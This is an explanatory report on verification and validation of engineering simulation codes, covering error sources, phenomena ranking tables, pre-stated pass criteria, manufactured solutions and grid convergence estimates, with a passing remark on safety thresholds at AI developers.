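# Verification and validation of simulation codes in high-consequence engineering, how it becomes rubber-stamping, and what it teaches about testing AI systems

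## What verification and validation are meant to establish

Verification and validation (V&V) is the work engineers do to find out how far they can trust a computer simulation of a physical system. Verification tests whether the software solves the equations its developers meant it to solve, and how accurately. Validation tests how closely the results agree with experiment for the simulation's intended use. Designers of aircraft, reactors, offshore structures and nuclear weapons all do V&V, which matters most when a simulation is used in place of a test that nobody can run.

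### From a physical law to a number

*Delivering Insight* (Larzelere, 2009), a history of the US weapons laboratories' computing programme, explains simulation with a cannonball dropped from a tower. The physical law is that gravity accelerates every falling object at 9.8 metres per second per second. From this law comes an equation for the distance fallen after a time t, ½gt², where g is that acceleration. A computer can calculate the ball's height at a series of moments separated by an interval called the time step. Shorter steps trace the fall more smoothly but require more arithmetic.

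A pocket calculator is enough for all this until the ball lands. Then shock waves run through the iron and the earth, the ball deforms, and the outcome depends on flaws inside the casting. The engineer now needs equations for the conservation of mass, momentum and energy at every point of the ball, in three dimensions, and nobody can solve those exactly for a real object. So the engineer divides the ball into a mesh of thousands or millions of small cells, and the code computes the approximate pressure, temperature and density in each cell at each time step.

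Conservation laws alone do not determine how iron behaves when struck. The code also needs an equation of state, which relates pressure to density and temperature, and a formula for how strongly the metal resists deformation. Codes for fluid flow need a turbulence model for a similar reason. These formulas, called closure models, approximate physics that the code cannot resolve, and they usually contain coefficients fitted to experiments. Weapons designers call these coefficients "knobs".

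A run of such a code produces a huge number of values, and the decision usually depends on one or two of them. If the question is whether the ball will crack, the quantity of interest is the peak stress in the iron. The National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012) says that every statement about accuracy must refer to a named quantity, because a code may predict a component's average stress well and its peak stress poorly in the same run.

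### Why some decisions rest on codes

A car maker can check a crash simulation by crashing a car, but some events cannot be tested this way. *Verification, Validation, and Predictive Capability in Computational Engineering and Physics* (Oberkampf, Trucano and Hirsch, 2003) gives as examples the catastrophic failure of a full-scale reactor containment building, a fire spreading through a high-rise office building and a nuclear weapon in a transport accident. In other industries tests are possible but slow and expensive, and competition pushes manufacturers to simulate more and test less.

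US nuclear weapons are the clearest case. Until 1992 the United States exploded weapons to learn whether they worked. President George H. W. Bush stopped the tests that year, and President Clinton kept the moratorium. The directors of the three weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) still had to tell the president every year whether the stockpile was safe and reliable. Scientists had used computers to help make such judgements since the 1940s, but as Larzelere recounts, one- and two-dimensional codes were good enough largely because scientists could check their results against underground tests.

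The end of nuclear testing also weakened the basis for trusting the codes. According to the National Research Council's *The Quality of Science and Engineering at the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2013), designers had set the codes' adjustable parameters using data from full nuclear tests, and could then predict the performance of devices they had not used for tuning. After 1992, the weapons increasingly differed from the versions that had been tested, because components aged and refurbished weapons contained different materials. Nobody could guarantee that the old settings still applied.

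The laboratories nevertheless came to rely heavily on simulation. Sandia National Laboratories' *Advanced Simulation and Computing (ASCI) Program Plan* for fiscal year 2001 describes how staff ran more than 23,000 simulations over three weeks in February 2000 to assess the structural integrity of the B61 Mod 11 bomb. They compared the predicted reliability with data from full-system tests, and the simulations became the major basis for the bomb's engineering certification.

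### Four activities that can come apart

Verification has two parts. Code verification tests whether the software correctly solves the equations it is meant to solve, by running problems with known answers. Solution verification estimates the numerical error in one particular calculation. Analysts have to repeat it for each quantity of interest and each new problem, since an error that is small in one may be large in the next. Validation measures how well the model's predictions agree with experiment for a stated use. Calibration adjusts the model's parameters until its output fits existing data.

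A falling ball shows how a code can pass one of these checks and fail another. Suppose a code ignores air resistance and moves the ball through each time step at the speed it had at the start of the step. The table compares its results with the fall of a basketball, calculated with air resistance using typical values (a mass of 0.62 kilograms, a diameter of 24 centimetres and a drag coefficient of 0.5).

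| Time to reach the ground | From 50 m | From 100 m |
|---|---|---|
| Exact solution of the code's equations (no air) | 3.2 s | 4.5 s |
| Code, steps of 0.01 s | 3.2 s | 4.5 s |
| Code, steps of 1 s | 3.7 s | 5.0 s |
| Code, steps of 0.01 s, g lowered to fit the 50 m drop | 3.8 s | 5.4 s |
| Basketball, with air resistance | 3.8 s | 6.2 s |

With the short step, the code reproduces the exact solution almost perfectly and passes both verification checks. But it fails validation because it is wrong about the basketball by 1.7 seconds at 100 metres. The same code would be accurate for a bowling ball, which air hardly slows at these speeds.

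The software is still correct with the one-second step, because its answer approaches the exact one as the step shrinks. But this particular calculation is off by half a second, so it fails solution verification. An analyst who compared it only with the basketball's 50-metre drop would still see good agreement, because the calculated time is 3.7 seconds, the measured time is 3.8, and the stopwatch readings scatter by a tenth of a second. The long step delays the computed ball and air resistance delays the real one, so the two errors nearly cancel at 50 metres, but not at 100. Oberkampf and colleagues warn that cancelling errors can make a solution appear validated, and they treat verification as the first step of validation.

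Calibration can mislead in much the same way. If the analyst lowers g to about 7, the short-step code matches the 50-metre drop exactly but misses the 100-metre drop by 0.8 seconds. The error is easy to spot here because g is known to be about 9.8, but a coefficient in a turbulence model often has no familiar value to check it against.

A code can also agree with every experiment it is compared with and still contain a programming error. If the programmer got a sign wrong in the lines that handle a ball thrown sideways, experiments that drop the ball vertically will never expose it. Large codes have so many combinations of options that no set of test problems can prove them free of mistakes. Codes for separate branches of physics may also each pass their own tests but give unreliable results when coupled.

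### Three sources of error

The gap between a computed value and the true one splits into three parts:

computed − true = (computed − exact solution of the equations) + (exact solution with the inputs used − exact solution with the correct inputs) + (exact solution with the correct inputs − true)

The first bracket is numerical error, the second is error from uncertain inputs, and the third is error in the model itself. For the basketball's 50-metre drop with one-second steps, the numerical error is +0.5 seconds, the input error is zero because the value of g is correct, and the model error is −0.6 seconds. The numerical and model errors nearly cancel, so an analyst who compares only the computed and actual fall times sees a difference of just −0.1 seconds.

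Oberkampf and colleagues identify five main sources of numerical error: a mesh that is too coarse, time steps that are too long, an iterative calculation that stops too early, rounding, and programming mistakes. Analysts can usually reduce error from the first four by using more computer time.

The National Research Council illustrates the treatment of uncertain inputs with a bowling ball. The analysts want to predict how long it takes to fall 100 metres, but their tower is only 60 metres high. They pretend to know only that g, the acceleration due to gravity, lies between 8 and 12 m/s². That uncertainty alone spreads the computed time from 4.1 to 5.0 seconds. They first calibrate the model, using drops from 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 metres to narrow the range of g. They then validate it by predicting the drop from 60 metres and comparing the prediction with a measurement, and the two agree well.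 Even for a problem this simple, the council's committee found that confidence in the 100-metre prediction "remains hard to quantify in any formal manner", because the method assumes that the model reproduces reality once g is right.

That assumption can conceal model error. Varying g, however widely, does not add air resistance to the equations. Engineers can detect model error only by comparing results with experiment, and reduce it only by improving the equations. Tuning can hide the error in an input value, as it does when g is set to 7 for the basketball.

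The distinction also changes what a probability means to the person acting on it. If a production line turns out one faulty weapon in ten, about a tenth of the stockpile will fail. If there is instead a one in ten chance that the science behind the design is wrong, each weapon still has a 10 per cent chance of failure, but either they all work or none does.

### How the weapons laboratories took up V&V

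The terms "verification" and "validation" predate the test moratorium. In 1979 the Society for Computer Simulation published a diagram that separated reality, the equations meant to describe it and the program that solves them. Verification meant checking the program against the equations, and validation meant checking it against reality. In 1987 the American Nuclear Society published *Guidelines for the Verification and Validation of Scientific and Engineering Computer Programs* for the nuclear power industry. The US Defense Department issued its own definitions in 1994. The American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics adapted those definitions in a 1998 guide for fluid dynamics, and specified that verification covers the accuracy of the numerical solution as well as the writing of the program.

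Also in 1998, Lee's Sandia report *Certainty in Stockpile Computing* recommended that the weapons laboratories adopt a formal V&V programme for scientific software. Lee argued that computing was becoming more central to managing the stockpile, that an erroneous simulation could have severe consequences, and that software failures in other fields had already caused financial losses and deaths.

By fiscal year 2001, the Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative (ASCI), the supercomputing effort of the US nuclear weapons laboratories, had made verification and validation (V&V) an independent element of its programme, reasoning that without new nuclear tests people would expect simulations to provide more confidence. The V&V staff were to measure and document how well the codes predicted, specify the experimental data needed for validation, and set minimum software requirements for the code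 projects. Their independence was limited in practice because they wrote the guidelines but the teams that developed the codes had to carry them out.

Methods and plans soon followed. Trucano, Pilch and Oberkampf (2002) set out a general approach to validation in *General Concepts for Experimental Validation of ASCI Code Applications*, and Wix, Bogdan and colleagues (2002) planned the verification and validation of electrical simulation software in *High Performance Electrical Modeling and Simulation Software Normal Environment Verification and Validation*.

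One disagreement about the meaning of "validation" remained after the standards were written. Oberkampf and colleagues hold that validation only measures the difference between computation and experiment. As they understand it, the Defense Department's community also includes the judgement that the difference is small enough for the application. The narrower usage seems safer because it keeps the measured difference, say 10 per cent, separate from any decision about what to do about it.

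### The argument that validation is impossible

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, rejected the terms "verification" and "validation". They were writing about models that governments use to justify policy, above all the groundwater models for the proposed nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The US Department of Energy had defined validation as determining that a model "indeed reflects the behavior of the real world". Oreskes and her colleagues argued that nobody could determine this.

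"Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences" argues that verifying a statement means demonstrating its truth, which is possible only in a closed system, where every component is independently known to be correct. A groundwater model is open because it needs values for the permeability of rock across blocks metres or kilometres wide, while geologists measure permeability on much smaller samples, in a few places. They would have to dig up the site to know the values everywhere. When such a model's prediction fails, the modellers often cannot tell whether the main theory or a supporting assumption is wrong.

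Success is even harder to interpret, because different models can produce the same output and errors can cancel unnoticed. It is a fallacy to infer from a good match that the model is true, just as it is a fallacy to infer rain from the fact that someone who stays at home when it rains is at home. A match can therefore only confirm a model to a degree, which rises with the number and variety of the tests. The record of calibrated groundwater models gave this argument some support. Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five studies that went back to check old forecasts, and none of the models had predicted the future accurately.

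Engineers concede most of this argument. Oberkampf and colleagues write that nobody can prove a physical model correct or a complex code free of errors, and that V&V assesses only the cases people have tested. They answer that engineering does not require "absolute truth", only a statistically meaningful comparison with measurements for an intended use. The bowling-ball model is false because it leaves out the air, but it is good enough for most purposes. On this view, V&V measures how far a model's results differ from measurements, without certifying that the model is true.

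The remaining disagreement about verification is then mostly over terminology. Oreskes and colleagues accept that the mathematical components of a model may be verifiable, though they would call comparing a code with known solutions "benchmarking". Babuška and Oden argue in *The Reliability of Computer Predictions* (2006) that engineers can carry out verification with a high degree of confidence and that validation is the major bottleneck.

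Oreskes and her co-authors had anticipated the reply that validation need only show a model is adequate for a given purpose. Analysts working on Yucca Mountain had proposed this standard, with compliance with federal regulations as the purpose. Oreskes and her co-authors answered that this left open whether the regulations were adequate. Another hydrologist had observed that if no model could meet a performance criterion, one would have to change the criterion to something more plausible but still acceptable, and Oreskes and her co-authors asked who decides what is acceptable.

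A second weakness in the engineers' position is prediction beyond the tests. Engineers can build parts to a specification and design an experiment around them, which hydrologists usually cannot. But the National Research Council concedes that in problems with many parameters, almost any new case lies outside the region the experiments cover. In this respect, a weapon that nobody may detonate is more like the waste repository than the bowling ball. "Adequate for a stated use" is a good answer to the charge that V&V claims too much, but only if someone states the use and the accuracy it needs before the results come in, and the analysts cannot loosen the requirement afterwards.

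## Stating the intended use and the pass criteria before the work starts

Planning starts with the decision the simulation will inform, because that decision determines what the code must predict and how accurately. The National Research Council gives the example of an aluminium rod striking a thick aluminium plate at high speed, much as a projectile strikes armour. A code could predict how deep the rod goes, how badly it damages the plate, how much metal flies back out or how the shock waves travel. An engineer improving the armour may need different results from one improving the projectile. The analyst first settles the quantity of interest, then the accuracy the decision needs, and then chooses the equations. In the council's example, the analyst needs to predict the depth of penetration to within a couple of millimetres.

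### From the decision to a pass criterion

The required accuracy depends on how close the prediction comes to a limit. Suppose a designer must decide whether to approve a plate 12 millimetres thick, and wants at least 3 millimetres of unbroken metal behind the rod. The limit on penetration is then 9 millimetres. The council's simulation gives a depth of about 7, so the designer can approve the plate only if the code's error is no more than 2 millimetres. In general, the code supports approval if

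C + U ≤ L

where C is the computed value, U is the largest error the evidence leaves plausible, and L is the limit.

The plan should also say what happens if the code misses its target. The designer might specify a thicker plate, or pay for a firing test before approving the thin one. *UQ's Role in Modeling and Simulation Planning, Credibility and Assessment* (Rider, Witkowski and Mousseau, 2015) describes how Sandia teams handle this. Analysts and customers agree at the start how thorough each part of the V&V work must be, then compare that target with the evidence they already have. Before the project goes further, everyone involved must either accept a shortfall and lower the target, or agree on a plan to reduce the shortfall. Many shortfalls remain because the project lacks the time, money or technical means to close them.

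### Ranking the physics

A code that simulates a real accident has to represent dozens of physical processes, and no project can test them all equally well. Engineers use a phenomena identification and ranking table (PIRT) to decide which ones to test most thoroughly. A panel of experts lists the processes that might affect the quantity of interest, then ranks each one by how strongly it affects that quantity and by how well existing models and data represent it.

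The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, first applied the technique to fire models in *A Phenomena Identification and Ranking Table (PIRT) Exercise for Nuclear Power Plant Fire Modeling Applications* (2008). Seven fire experts met three times, for three days each time. Their first scenario was an electrical fire inside a cabinet in a control room shared by two reactors. The quantity of interest was the time until the fire forced the operators to leave and run the plant from elsewhere. The table shows six of the panel's rankings, using the majority view where members disagreed about importance.

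| Process | Importance | Adequacy of models | Priority level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire spreading beyond the cabinet | High | Low | 1 |
| Rate at which the cabinet fire releases heat | High | Medium | 2 |
| Operators' response to the fire | High | Uncertain | 3 |
| Smoke filling the room | High | High | 4 |
| Heat passing into the walls | Low | High | 4 |
| Fire spreading among the cabinet's contents | Low | Low | 4 |

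High adequacy means the panel believed at least one mature model covered the process across the whole range of conditions, and low adequacy means the form of the model was still unknown or speculative. Level 1 processes need research most, while Level 3 processes need exploring before anyone can say how much they matter or how well the models represent them.

The first and last rows show how the table can be used to choose experiments. Models were poor both for fire spreading between components inside the cabinet and for fire spreading beyond it, but the panel thought only the second would change when the operators had to leave. No cabinet fire test had explored whether flames would reach other combustible material, and the panel thought moderate extensions of existing test methods could supply the data. A laboratory with money for one series of burns should therefore put combustible objects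 beside the cabinet rather than study how fire moves inside it. Smoke filling the room matters just as much to the operators, but the panel thought existing models already handled it well.

Some problems can be solved without a better model. The control room had a false ceiling of open plastic grating, and most of the panel thought its effect on the fire was important and poorly understood. Panel members pointed out that the plant could remove the ceiling.

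The rankings apply only to the quantity of interest for which the panel made them. In another scenario, 53,000 litres of lubricating oil burned in a pool beneath a turbine. Smoke production was a level 1 process when the question was whether the fire would damage equipment in the control room next door, because smoke could pass through a hole in the wall. For the question of whether the turbine building's steel frame would collapse, the only level 1 process was the breaking of the windows, which would change the air supply to the fire. The heating of the steel was also highly important, but the panel judged that research since the attacks of 11 September 2001 had produced adequate models of it.

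A PIRT is still only a record of expert opinion. Panelists ranked the plume of flame and hot gas from the burning cabinet anywhere from low to high importance, and the moderator recorded their reasons without forcing a consensus. The panel also tended to rate more processes as highly important in the first scenario than in later ones, which suggests that its rankings partly reflected its experience with the method. The table also leaves out any process that no expert thinks of.

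### Where the table came from

PIRTs grew out of the NRC's work in the late 1980s on accidents in which a large cooling pipe breaks and the fuel overheats. Since 1974 the regulations had limited the fuel's metal cladding to 2,200°F (1,204°C) and required analysts to calculate its temperature with deliberately pessimistic assumptions. In one early study, removing several of these assumptions lowered a late temperature peak by about 700°F. In August 1988 the NRC approved a revised rule that let plant owners use realistic codes instead if they quantified the uncertainty and included it when comparing the result with the limit. This is the C + U ≤ L test, with L set by regulation.

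*Quantifying Reactor Safety Margins* (Boyack, Duffey and colleagues, 1988) sets out a 14-step method for meeting the rule, called code scaling, applicability and uncertainty (CSAU). "Scaling" means whether a code that works for small test rigs also works for a full-size reactor. Analysts first specify the accident and the plant, then rank the processes, since quantifying the uncertainty in every process would cost too much. In the fourth step they freeze the code, so that later changes to it cannot affect the conclusions unnoticed. They then check whether the code can represent the highly ranked processes, choose experiments that test those processes, and combine the errors they find. The ranking covered only importance, and the analysts judged the adequacy of the code's models separately.

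*Phenomena identification and ranking tables (PIRT) for LBLOCA*, an early paper on the same type of accident, describes two ways to produce the ranking. A panel of experts named the processes they considered most important. In parallel, a team of analysts listed every plausible process and compared each with every other in the same reactor component. They put these comparisons into a matrix and used its principal eigenvector to rank the processes. If process A matters twice as much as B, and B three times as much as C, the matrix has the rows (1, 2, 6), (1/2, 1, 3) and (1/6, 1/3, 1), and its principal eigenvector gives A, B and C weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Real judgements are seldom this consistent, and when they aren't, the eigenvector gives a compromise between them.

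The CSAU team tried the method on a Westinghouse reactor. For the last temperature peak of the accident, they calculated a 95 per cent probability that the cladding would stay at or below 1,336°F. They then added 236°F for effects that the calculation had left out or handled badly. The largest part, 160°F, was for a heat-transfer formula that the code implemented in a way that made the reactor look safer. The total of 1,572°F was still 628°F below the limit. The team could reach a clear verdict despite the known defect in the code because they could estimate its effect and compare the corrected figure with a limit they had not chosen.

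The NRC has continued to use PIRTs, especially for fuel that stays in the reactor longer than usual. *Implications From the Phenomenon Identification and Ranking Tables (PIRTs)* (Meyer, 2001) draws research suggestions from the rankings for three types of accident involving such fuel. *Phenomena Identification and Ranking Tables on High Burnup Fuel Fragmentation, Relocation, Dispersal* (Palazov, Bolger and colleagues, 2024) applies the technique to what happens when the fuel breaks up and escapes from its cladding.

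### Experiments from single effects to the full system

In the next planning step, engineers choose experiments for the highly ranked processes and arrange them in a validation hierarchy. The hierarchy in the 1998 guide from the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics has four tiers. Unit problems isolate one physical effect in a simple geometry, benchmark cases combine a few effects in simplified hardware, subsystem cases use a real part of the machine, and the top tier is the complete system. For the control-room fire, the tiers might be a single burning cable, a bundle of cables in a ventilated steel box, a real cabinet, and a furnished control room.

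Experiments in the upper tiers resemble the intended use more closely, but they make it harder to tell why a prediction was wrong. Rider and colleagues recommend testing the basic models in special-purpose experiments with relatively small errors, because several errors mix in a large test and their sources can be hidden. But a code can predict every unit problem well and still fail when the effects interact, so a plan needs experiments from several tiers.

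Reactor engineers similarly distinguish separate-effects tests, which study one process or component, from integral-effects tests, which reproduce the course of an accident in a scaled-down plant. Boyack and colleagues required both. They also told analysts to divide the test rigs and the real reactor into cells the same way, which stops anyone from choosing a different mesh for each experiment to make the code look more accurate.

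The size of the test rig also matters. After a pipe breaks, some of the emergency cooling water escapes through the break before it reaches the bottom of the reactor vessel. Researchers at Brookhaven National Laboratory compared the code's predictions with tests at one-fifteenth, two-fifteenths, one-fifth and full scale. The code predicted too much water reaching the bottom in the small rigs and too little at full scale. An analyst who had only the small-rig results would have lowered the full-scale prediction when it needed to be raised.

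Nobody can break the main cooling pipe of a working reactor to see what happens, so the top tier of this hierarchy stays empty. Boyack and colleagues treated good agreement with the scaled-down plants as supporting evidence and did not transfer the measured error directly to the full-size reactor. When full-scale tests are impossible, the team should state this in the plan at the start and explain what evidence it will use instead.

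### Matching the rigour to the risk

In 2018 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published V&V 40, a standard for computer models of medical devices. It ties the rigour of V&V to model influence, which is how much weight the model's result carries in the decision compared with other evidence, and decision consequence, which is how much harm a wrong decision could do. The greater the two are together, the stronger the evidence for the model must be, for example from finer meshes, more experiments or test conditions closer to the real use.

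The same reasoning applies to a fire simulation code. An engineer might use one to shortlist positions for a smoke detector, then test each position with real smoke. The code has little influence here, because the test would expose a bad prediction, and a mistake would delay the work by a few days. The engineer might also use the code to support a request for an exemption from a fire-protection rule, one of the uses that the NRC panel had in mind. If the exemption removes a barrier around cables needed to shut the reactor down, an error could cause severe harm, and nobody will test the prediction with a real fire in that room. The second use needs far stronger evidence, even though the software is the same.

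Grading influence and consequence takes judgement, and a team short of time has an incentive to describe its code as just one input among several. A useful check is to ask what the decision-maker would do without the code's result. The simulations used in certifying the B61 Mod 11 bomb plainly had high influence.

### When the criteria come after the results

In the armour plate example, the code predicts a depth of 7 millimetres and must be right to within 2. If a test rod goes in 10 millimetres, the code has failed, and the plate no longer has the margin the designer wanted. But if nobody had written the tolerance down, the analyst could point out that the code was within 30 per cent, that it got the shape of the crater right, or that the rod may have been travelling faster than intended. Any of these points might be true, but the analyst would have had no reason to look for them if the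 rod had stopped at 8 millimetres. Without a written tolerance, a critic who wanted the code rejected could also demand agreement to half a millimetre.

Choosing the quantity of interest afterwards is just as risky. Suppose a poor code has a one in five chance of matching any measurement by luck, and the analyst compares ten independent measurements. The chance of at least one match is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. Measurements from a single test are usually related, which lowers the figure, but picking the best match will still make a poor code look good. Validation formulas cannot correct for this if the report leaves out the other nine comparisons. Fixing the quantity and the tolerance beforehand, as some AI developers do with the thresholds in their safety frameworks, at least makes any later change visible.

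### Revising a criterion

One objection is that nobody knows at the start how much accuracy a decision will need. The designer could not have arrived at 2 millimetres before the code had predicted 7. Rider and colleagues add that V&V is often a "wicked" problem, one that people cannot fully understand until they try to solve it and must redefine as they learn more.

A simple way to resolve the first difficulty is to fix the limit and the rule for comparing the prediction with it, and let the required accuracy follow. The regulations for reactor cooling set a temperature limit but did not specify how accurate a code had to be. After 1988, the owner of a plant with a large margin could use a less accurate code than the owner of a plant with a small margin.

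The second requires revisions that other people can check. Each revision should record the date, the old and new criteria, the reason for the change, and whether the analysts had already seen the result. The reason should be one they would have accepted even if the result had been the opposite. When the NRC revised the cooling rule, it re-examined its own limits and decided to keep them.

Rider and colleagues describe such a revision in a Sandia project to predict when a metal plate would fail as a punch struck it. The model assumed that the plate could not slip in its clamp. At the start, the team rated the assumption's importance as high and its validation as low, a combination that Sandia's colour code marks red, for unacceptable. After several experiments, the experimenters examined the clamped plate and concluded that it was not slipping. The team then lowered the assumption's importance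 to "low", which turned the cell green, and marked the change in the final table.

The revision was reasonable because the inspection could have shown that the plate was slipping. But the validation ranking had not improved, and the finding applies only to a plate held as firmly as the one in the test. Anyone who reuses the model for a different mounting should change the importance back to "high" until they have checked the new clamp.

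## Checking the code and the calculation against the mathematics

Engineers check a code's mathematics before they compare its results with experiment, because tuning the model to fit the data can hide numerical error. In code verification, they look for mistakes in the code by measuring how fast the error shrinks as the mesh gets finer. In solution verification, they use the same behaviour to estimate the error in a calculation whose exact answer nobody knows. Rider (2022) writes in *Verification and Validation Using the Null Hypothesis as a Philosophical Grounding* that the rate of convergence matters most in code verification, while the size of the error matters most in solution verification.

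### Order of accuracy

The falling-ball code from the start of this report takes 3.7 seconds to bring the ball down from 50 metres when the time step is one second. The exact answer is 3.2. The error is about half the time step, so halving the step halves the error, and mathematicians call such a method first-order accurate. In general, if h is the size of a cell or a time step, the error of a sound method follows

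error ≈ A hᵖ

where A depends on the problem and p is the order of accuracy. Halving h divides the error by 2ᵖ, which is 2 for a first-order method and 4 for a second-order one.

The order comes from the formula the code uses. Take the equation −u″ = f, which gives the steady temperature u across a wall that a heat source f warms from inside. The code stores u only at points a distance h apart, so it approximates the second derivative u″ from neighbouring values:

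u″(x) ≈ [u(x + h) − 2u(x) + u(x − h)] / h²

If we expand u(x + h) and u(x − h) as Taylor series around x, the odd powers of h cancel. The largest remaining error is h²/12 times the fourth derivative of u, so the method is second-order. Analysts call this the formal order, because they derive it on paper. The observed order is what the software achieves when it runs:

p = log(E₁/E₂) / log(h₁/h₂)

where E₁ and E₂ are the errors on meshes with cells of size h₁ and h₂. If the observed and formal orders disagree, the software may contain a mistake, or the meshes may be too coarse for the error formula to hold.

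### Manufacturing an exact solution

To measure an error, the tester needs an exact solution, but the equations in engineering codes rarely have one that anybody can write down. In the method of manufactured solutions, the tester picks a solution first and works out which problem it solves.

For the heated wall, the tester can choose u = sin(πx), with x running from 0 at one face to 1 at the other. This temperature is zero at both faces and 1 in the middle. Differentiating twice gives u″ = −π² sin(πx), so the heat source is f = π² sin(πx). The tester gives the code this source and the zero temperatures at the faces. The code should return sin(πx), with an error that falls by a factor of four each time the tester halves the cell width.

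Suppose two programmers each write this code, and one makes an off-by-one index error that gives every point the heat meant for its neighbour. The table gives the largest error anywhere in the wall, using round figures chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Mesh | Error, correct code | Observed order | Error, faulty code | Observed order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 0.0400 | | 0.0400 | |
| Medium (cells half the size) | 0.0100 | 2.00 | 0.0210 | 0.93 |
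| Fine (half again) | 0.0025 | 2.00 | 0.0108 | 0.96 |

The faulty code's error also shrinks with every refinement, and on the fine mesh it is about 1 per cent of the peak temperature, which is hard to see in a plot. A tester who checks only whether the answer improves or the curve looks right will pass both codes. But the faulty code's observed order is about 1 when it should be 2. The mistake moves the heat sideways by one cell, which adds an error proportional to h, and on fine meshes this is larger than the expected error proportional to h². To get the error down to 0.0001, the correct code needs cells five times smaller than those of the fine mesh, while the faulty code needs cells more than a hundred times smaller.

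A manufactured solution doesn't have to be physically possible, which makes the method practical for complicated equations. *Development of Anisotropic Magnetized Viscosity for Magnetized Liner Inertial Fusion Simulations* (2026) applies it to FLASH, a code for simulating fusion experiments. The viscosity of a magnetised plasma has five coefficients, and the equations are too long to solve by hand. The developers wrote down a velocity field, substituted it into the equations and derived the source term symbolically.

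FLASH's new viscosity solver is second-order in space and first-order in time, so its error has the form A h² + B Δt, where h is the cell size and Δt is the time step. If the tester refines the mesh but leaves the time step alone, the error stops falling once B Δt dominates, and a correct code seems to fail. The tester can avoid this by dividing the time step by four each time the cell size is halved, so that both parts of the error fall together. *FrFNO* (2026), which verifies a solver for equations with fractional derivatives, instead measures the two orders separately. It sets up the manufactured problem so that the mesh contributes no error when measuring the order in time, and the time step contributes none when measuring the order in space.

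### What a manufactured solution can miss

Because u = sin(πx) is zero at both faces, it would not expose a mistake in the lines of code that handle nonzero temperatures there. Using u = 1 + x + sin(πx) would expose such a mistake, because the temperatures at the faces are 1 and 2. The second derivative is the same, so f is too.

A worse choice is u = x(1 − x). Its fourth derivative is zero, so the correct code gives the exact answer on every mesh, leaving no error from which to measure the order of accuracy. The faulty code would also give the exact answer, because the heat source is 2 at every point and giving each point its neighbour's heat changes nothing. A manufactured solution has to vary enough to exercise every term in the equations and every type of boundary the intended use needs.

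A failed test can also be hard to interpret. In *Inverted model selection in physics-informed neural networks* (2026), one version of the manufactured flow gave an observed order of −0.06, so the error grew slightly as the mesh got finer. The author measured again without the outer part of the flow and got the same result, so the problem was not confined to the boundary. The test the paper finally reports gave an order of 1.99 on the two finest meshes, against a formal order of 2.

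Testers also have to decide how close the measured order must be to the expected one. *Implicit-adjoint finite-volume topology optimization of two-dimensional conjugate heat transfer* (2026) uses a two-dimensional version of the wall problem, with the solution sin(πx) sin(πy), and reports an order of 2.00. It reports 0.81 for heat carried by a moving fluid and treats this as consistent with a first-order method. The trend over several meshes is the best guide here. If the order climbs from 0.81 towards 1 as the cells shrink, the code is probably correct, but if it stays at 0.81, testers should look for a mistake.

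Refining the mesh without a known solution is a much weaker test. *FrFNO* points out that it establishes only self-convergence, meaning that the answers approach a fixed value. A code that used twice the correct conductivity would also converge, but to the wrong temperature.

The expected order also depends on the problem. At a shock wave, pressure and density jump, and the Taylor series behind the formal order no longer applies. Rider notes that shocks limit a code to first-order accuracy or worse, however sophisticated its method. In one comparison on a standard shock problem, a fifth-order method needed six times as much computing as a second-order one and was less accurate almost everywhere. Its error shrank faster, as h to the power 4/5 rather than 2/3, but it would have overtaken the simpler method only on a mesh of about two million cells. Developers had little chance of learning this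 from the literature. Rider checked four well-known papers on shock methods, published from 1978 to the mid-1990s, and all of them reported run times but not errors or convergence rates.

### Estimating the error in a real calculation

Now suppose an engineer measures how a real wall heats up and enters the measured pattern into the correct code. Nobody knows the exact solution. The quantity of interest is the peak temperature, in hundreds of degrees Celsius, and the code gives 0.9600, 0.9900 and 0.9975 on three meshes, each twice as fine as the last.

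Call the fine, medium and coarse results T₁, T₂ and T₃, and the unknown exact value T. If the error follows A hᵖ, then

T₁ = T + A hᵖ

T₂ = T + A (2h)ᵖ

T₃ = T + A (4h)ᵖ

These are three equations in the three unknowns T, A and p. Subtracting each from the next gives T₂ − T₁ = A hᵖ (2ᵖ − 1) and T₃ − T₂ = 2ᵖ A hᵖ (2ᵖ − 1). Dividing the second difference by the first leaves

2ᵖ = (T₃ − T₂) / (T₂ − T₁) = (−0.0300) / (−0.0075) = 4

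so the observed order is 2, as it should be. The exact value is then

T = T₁ + (T₁ − T₂) / (2ᵖ − 1) = 0.9975 + 0.0075/3 = 1.0000

This is Richardson extrapolation, named after the British mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson. It puts the error in the fine-mesh result at 0.0025, but that figure is itself only an estimate. In the 1990s Patrick Roache, an American specialist in computational fluid dynamics, proposed multiplying it by a safety factor and reporting it as a percentage of the fine-mesh result. He called this the grid convergence index:

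GCI = F × |T₁ − T₂| / [|T₁| (2ᵖ − 1)]

The safety factor F is 1.25 if the analyst has measured the order on three meshes, and 3 if the analyst has only two meshes and must assume the order. For the wall, the index is 1.25 × 0.0075 / (0.9975 × 3), or about 0.3 per cent. If each mesh is finer than the last by a ratio r other than 2, r replaces 2 in these formulas.

The analyst still has to choose where to centre the error bar. Rider (2015), in *A (more) Holistic Approach to Uncertainty Estimation*, prefers the extrapolated value because it is the best estimate available. The choice can change a decision. Suppose the wall must not exceed 1.002, and numerical error is the only error. A bar centred on the fine-mesh result reaches 0.9975 + 0.0031 = 1.0006, so the wall passes, but a bar centred on the extrapolated value reaches 1.0031, so the wall fails. An engineer who chooses the centre in the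 plan can't later pick whichever one gives the more welcome answer.

A fourth mesh, with the cell size halved again, is a good test of the whole procedure. If the theory holds, the result should be 0.9994. A result of 1.0020 would show that the theory does not hold.

Analysts often use a check that takes less work, comparing the index for the two finer meshes with the index for the two coarser ones. After allowing for the factor 2ᵖ, the ratio should be close to 1. But if the analyst has calculated p from the same three results, the ratio always equals T₁/T₂, which is close to 1 whenever the two finer meshes give similar results. The check is informative only if p comes from theory or from other meshes. In *Inverted model selection in physics-informed neural networks*, the index fell from 1.41 to 0.89 per cent, but the ratio was 0.62, and the observed order was still dropping, from 2.30 to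 1.99. The author concluded that the coarsest mesh was not yet fine enough for the theory to apply.

### When the meshes are too coarse

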